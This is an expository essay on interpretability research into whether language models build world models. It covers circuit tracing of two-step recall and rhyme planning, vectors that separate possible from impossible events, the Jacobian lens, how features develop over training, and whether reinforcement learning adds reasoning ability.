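Predicting several tokens ahead can also teach a network things that aren't true of its world. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tiny network trained on two paths, from A to C to E and from B to D to E. Next-token training teaches it only the steps in the data. When it also has to predict two steps ahead, it starts to link A to D, a step that never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so the correction that teaches the network to expect E two steps after A strengthens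 A's links to both C and D.

They reduced this problem by also training the network's predictions of later steps to match its hidden states when it reaches those steps. On the shortest-path taxi routes, this raised the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of routes that were valid when 1% of moves were replaced from 69% to 73%. Ordinary training on random walks had already given a compression score of 0.50, so more varied routes seem to help far more than a better objective.

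### Why behaviour and internal structure can disagree

Behavioural tests measure how well a whole system works under particular conditions, so a failure doesn't show whether the fault lies in the map, in how the network tracks its position, or in how it chooses among legal moves. A good score can also mislead. After 200 training steps, Beckmann and colleagues' small taxi network scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal moves. A network can get such a score by making the same wrong predictions after both routes.

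Probes and interventions can show that a network contains a map and uses it, but not how reliably it uses the map in situations the researchers haven't tested. Vafa and colleagues cite this as one reason to test how networks learn new tasks instead. Their inductive bias probe measures what carries over to a new task, which depends on both what the network had already learned and how the further training changes it.

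Disagreements between these tests are hardest to resolve in large language models. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was only 0.21. We can't tell from its answers alone whether GPT-4 failed to work out the possible arrangements or worked them out but didn't use them.

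## What has been found inside large models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text, unlike taxi routes or Othello moves, comes with no street map or board to compare with a model's activity. Researchers studying large language models therefore often choose a question whose answer depends on one unstated fact, look for a representation of that fact inside the model, and change the representation to see whether the answer changes to match.

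### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two names must often appear in the same texts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the model's activity to find out which route it takes.

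The researchers first trained a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction for the stand-in's errors. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak links, and manually grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing features in that model.

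In the diagram for this prompt, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

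An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". But the diagram showed a shortcut alongside the two steps, so the model seems to have both. The second step may be just a stored link from Texas to Austin. The experiment shows that the model can chain facts together, but provides little evidence about how it stores each one.

The same method gives some evidence of planning, which the Othello work on delayed effects could not provide. Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended its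 line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each original prompt. This worked only when they made the new features about four times as strong as normal.

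To see whether languages commonly share features, researchers ran the same paragraphs through the model in different languages and compared the active features. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese or French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Many of the shared features still have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

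The machinery the model shares across the three languages is evidence against a separate collection of rules for each. A model that had learned only which words occur together in each language would not need shared machinery, though sharing might be a compact way to store three sets of similar statistics, since "small" and its translations appear in similar contexts. Even the model's narrow rules can have wide uses. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, found in plain sums, also helped the model predict the year in which a journal volume appeared.

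These findings all come from prompts on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so the diagram for the French version of the "opposite" question couldn't explain a crucial step that worked by changing where attention went. The case studies show that these mechanisms exist in a large model, but not how much of its behaviour depends on them.

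### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A model of the world should distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this, using sentences such as "Someone cooled a drink with ice". Replacing "ice" with "snow" makes the event improbable, "fire" makes it impossible, and "yesterday" makes it nonsense. They studied models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion weights.

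For every two categories, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the full stop of many paired sentences, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences. In an invented example where the residual stream has only two numbers, the ice sentence gives (3, 1) and the fire sentence gives (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). If a second pair has a difference of (2, 0), the average is (2, −0.5). To classify a new pair of sentences with activity (2, 2) and (1, 3), they would multiply each sentence's activity by this average entry by entry and add up the products. The first sentence scores 3 and the second 0.5, so the first is classified as more probable.

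The hardest distinction was between improbable and impossible events. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) puts accuracy on distinctions like this at roughly 85%, where guessing would give 50%. For models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors did at least as well as the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, and sometimes much better. Results for smaller models were mixed. The researchers built the vectors from sentences that broke the laws of physics, but also tested them on other violations, such as a person being born with wings.

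Lepori and colleagues compared their vectors with sentence probability, random directions, and the main directions in which the model's activity varies, but not with static word embeddings. However, one of their tests serves much the same purpose. It pairs sentences that contain the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Averaged static embeddings are identical for the two sentences and so can't distinguish them, but the vectors reliably did.

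That test covers only the difference between probable events and nonsense. For improbable and impossible events, where the sentences differ by a word such as "snow" or "fire", static embeddings might account for part of the 85%, because "snow" and "drink" are both associated with cold and "fire" is not.

The vectors also match people's uncertainty. The researchers measured each sentence along three of the vectors and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would call the event possible, always leaving out the sentence they were predicting. These are some results for Gemma-2-9B:

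| Someone is about to... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The percentages in the third column come from the statistical model, which learned from people's answers to other sentences, so they aren't the language model's own estimates. But the language model's activity evidently gave the statistical model a scale to learn from, on which five days without sleep falls between five hours and five years. A list of permitted word combinations wouldn't produce such a scale.

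Evidence that models use the vectors is weaker. Adding the "impossible" vector to Gemma-2-2B while it completed "Someone fed the child with a" changed the completions from "spoon" and "bottle of milk" to "new song" and "video game". Other attempts failed, and the main measure of success was how improbable the new text was under the unsteered model. Text would also score higher on that measure if steering had only damaged the model's output. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

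### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for intermediate facts more systematically. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a small amount of that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later in the text.

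To find the directions, the researchers calculated how small changes to the stream at one layer affect the model's final layer, at the current position and all later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. If a nudge of 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.02 in one context, by 0.04 in another and not at all in a third, the average rise is 0.02, or 0.2 per unit of nudge. Averaging separates a general tendency to output "spider" from the nudge's effects in a single sentence.

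Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

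The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer, 6. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate fact, the animal, with swapping the answer. Swapping the animal took effect at an earlier depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then determines the number of legs.

Another experiment comes close to the test that the work on maps lacked. Researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model in the same way for several questions, and the answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the matching answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

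The swap shows that many parts of the model use the same code for a country. But it exchanges one name for another, which isn't quite the same as moving a city on a map. Even a model with nothing but associations would give answers about China if its prompt had said "China". The spider result is more informative because the model had to supply the name itself.

### What doesn't depend on these words

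The same directions affected the model's output in some tasks but not in others. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it named the passage's language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active about as often in both tasks. A property that is readable from a model's activity can therefore affect one answer and be irrelevant to another, so whether the model uses it has to be asked about each task separately.

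Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

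The experiment suggests that much of the model's fluency doesn't depend on these directions and may well come from local rules or word statistics. It also suggests that answering two-step questions depends on a smaller set of representations that many parts of the model can share. None of the three views describes both by itself.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The researchers partly addressed this by finding representations of the intermediate facts with another method and splitting each into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented it from reactivating the directions.

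The method also misses any concept whose name takes more than one token, which includes most people and many places. This makes failed swaps hard to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut or the direction may have been a poor match for the concept.

The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that theory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their tests of two-step recall don't depend on the answer.

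Their main results come from Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Elie's longer follow-up, *J-space, open models*, found a similar division into early, middle and late layers in open models. It also tested whether a nudge to the middle layers affects the output for longer than one elsewhere, as one might expect if those layers hold information for later use. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect faded steadily in every layer and lasted longest in the early ones. Elie says that he isn't an expert and that an AI model ran nearly all the work, so these results need checking.

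### When features appear during training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed the growth of features by comparing copies of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models saved at different points in training. The models had about 1 billion weights. Separate feature lists for each copy would be hard to match up, so they learned one list that describes several copies at once. They then estimated how much each feature helped each copy make verbs agree with their subjects.

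Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. For each feature, the table shows how its total effect divides among three copies of the model:

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
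| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features mostly detect particular tokens, and later ones cover whole categories. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. The order isn't perfectly neat, since the detector for "woman" lost importance and then regained some. The descriptions also depend on people's judgments of what the examples have in common. Still, the trend fits what Lepori and colleagues saw in OLMo-2-7B, which could separate nonsense from the other categories first and improbable events from impossible ones last.

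So the word-statistics view describes an early stage of training fairly well, just as it described the plateau in the invented biographies. Learning also continues after test scores level off. OLMo's accuracy on agreement changed little after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity was still changing at 3 trillion.

The dates need some caution because training changes both the hidden state and the output weights that turn it into scores. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave an early copy of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". The copy scored "is" higher than "are", but "are" scored higher when they applied the finished model's output weights to the same hidden state. The early copy already encoded that the subject was plural, but its output didn't yet show it.

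He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and had little effect on the final loss. In Pythia, the output weights reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or after very roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. This happens between two of the copies that Bayazit and colleagues compared. They judged each feature by its effect on the output, so some features that seem to appear after 4 billion tokens may have formed earlier.

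### What prediction taught and what came later

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 are commercial products, and prediction was only the first part of their training. Developers then train such models on examples of instructions and good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The Dallas and spider experiments therefore show how a finished product works, but not which stage of training made it work that way.

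Gurnee and colleagues compared one of their models with its base model and found that later training had changed what appears in the directions. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety became active while the model was still processing a user's message. The comparison doesn't show how much of the two-step mechanism came from next-word prediction. The studies of saved copies give clearer evidence because those models had been trained only to predict text, but they concern much simpler abilities.

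Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out those of the base model. One way to investigate is to allow many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one.

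| | One attempt: average success | 256 attempts: average success |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, where an answer may be a single number, but they are a poor explanation in programming, where the code has to pass tests.

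*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia researchers, reports the opposite for longer training on more varied tasks. Its model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already been trained on reasoning written by a reward-trained model, so it wasn't a base model in the sense used here. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data in an artificial setting. Reinforcement learning extended their models' abilities only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but within reach.

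Considering long solutions helps reconcile these results. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes about one solution in 1,000. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% brings that to about one in three. The base model could already do every step, but it completed the full solution so rarely that 256 attempts would usually all fail. Whether to call the improvement a new ability is partly a matter of taste. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never writes, so it needs some success to start from.

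A higher score after training may reflect little new learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard set of maths problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing. Most of the improvement came from something already in the Qwen model. This may include the test problems themselves, since other researchers found that the model could often complete their text from the opening words.

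A benchmark score mixes what a model learned from prediction with the effects of later training, and often with the benefits of writing out long reasoning or using tools. When an OpenAI model found a proof in May 2026, the result was strong evidence of what the whole system could do, but much weaker evidence of what the model had learned from next-token training. Giving the base model many attempts at each problem would help, but those results are also becoming harder to interpret, because developers now add worked solutions to the training text, some of them written by models that have already been through reinforcement learning.
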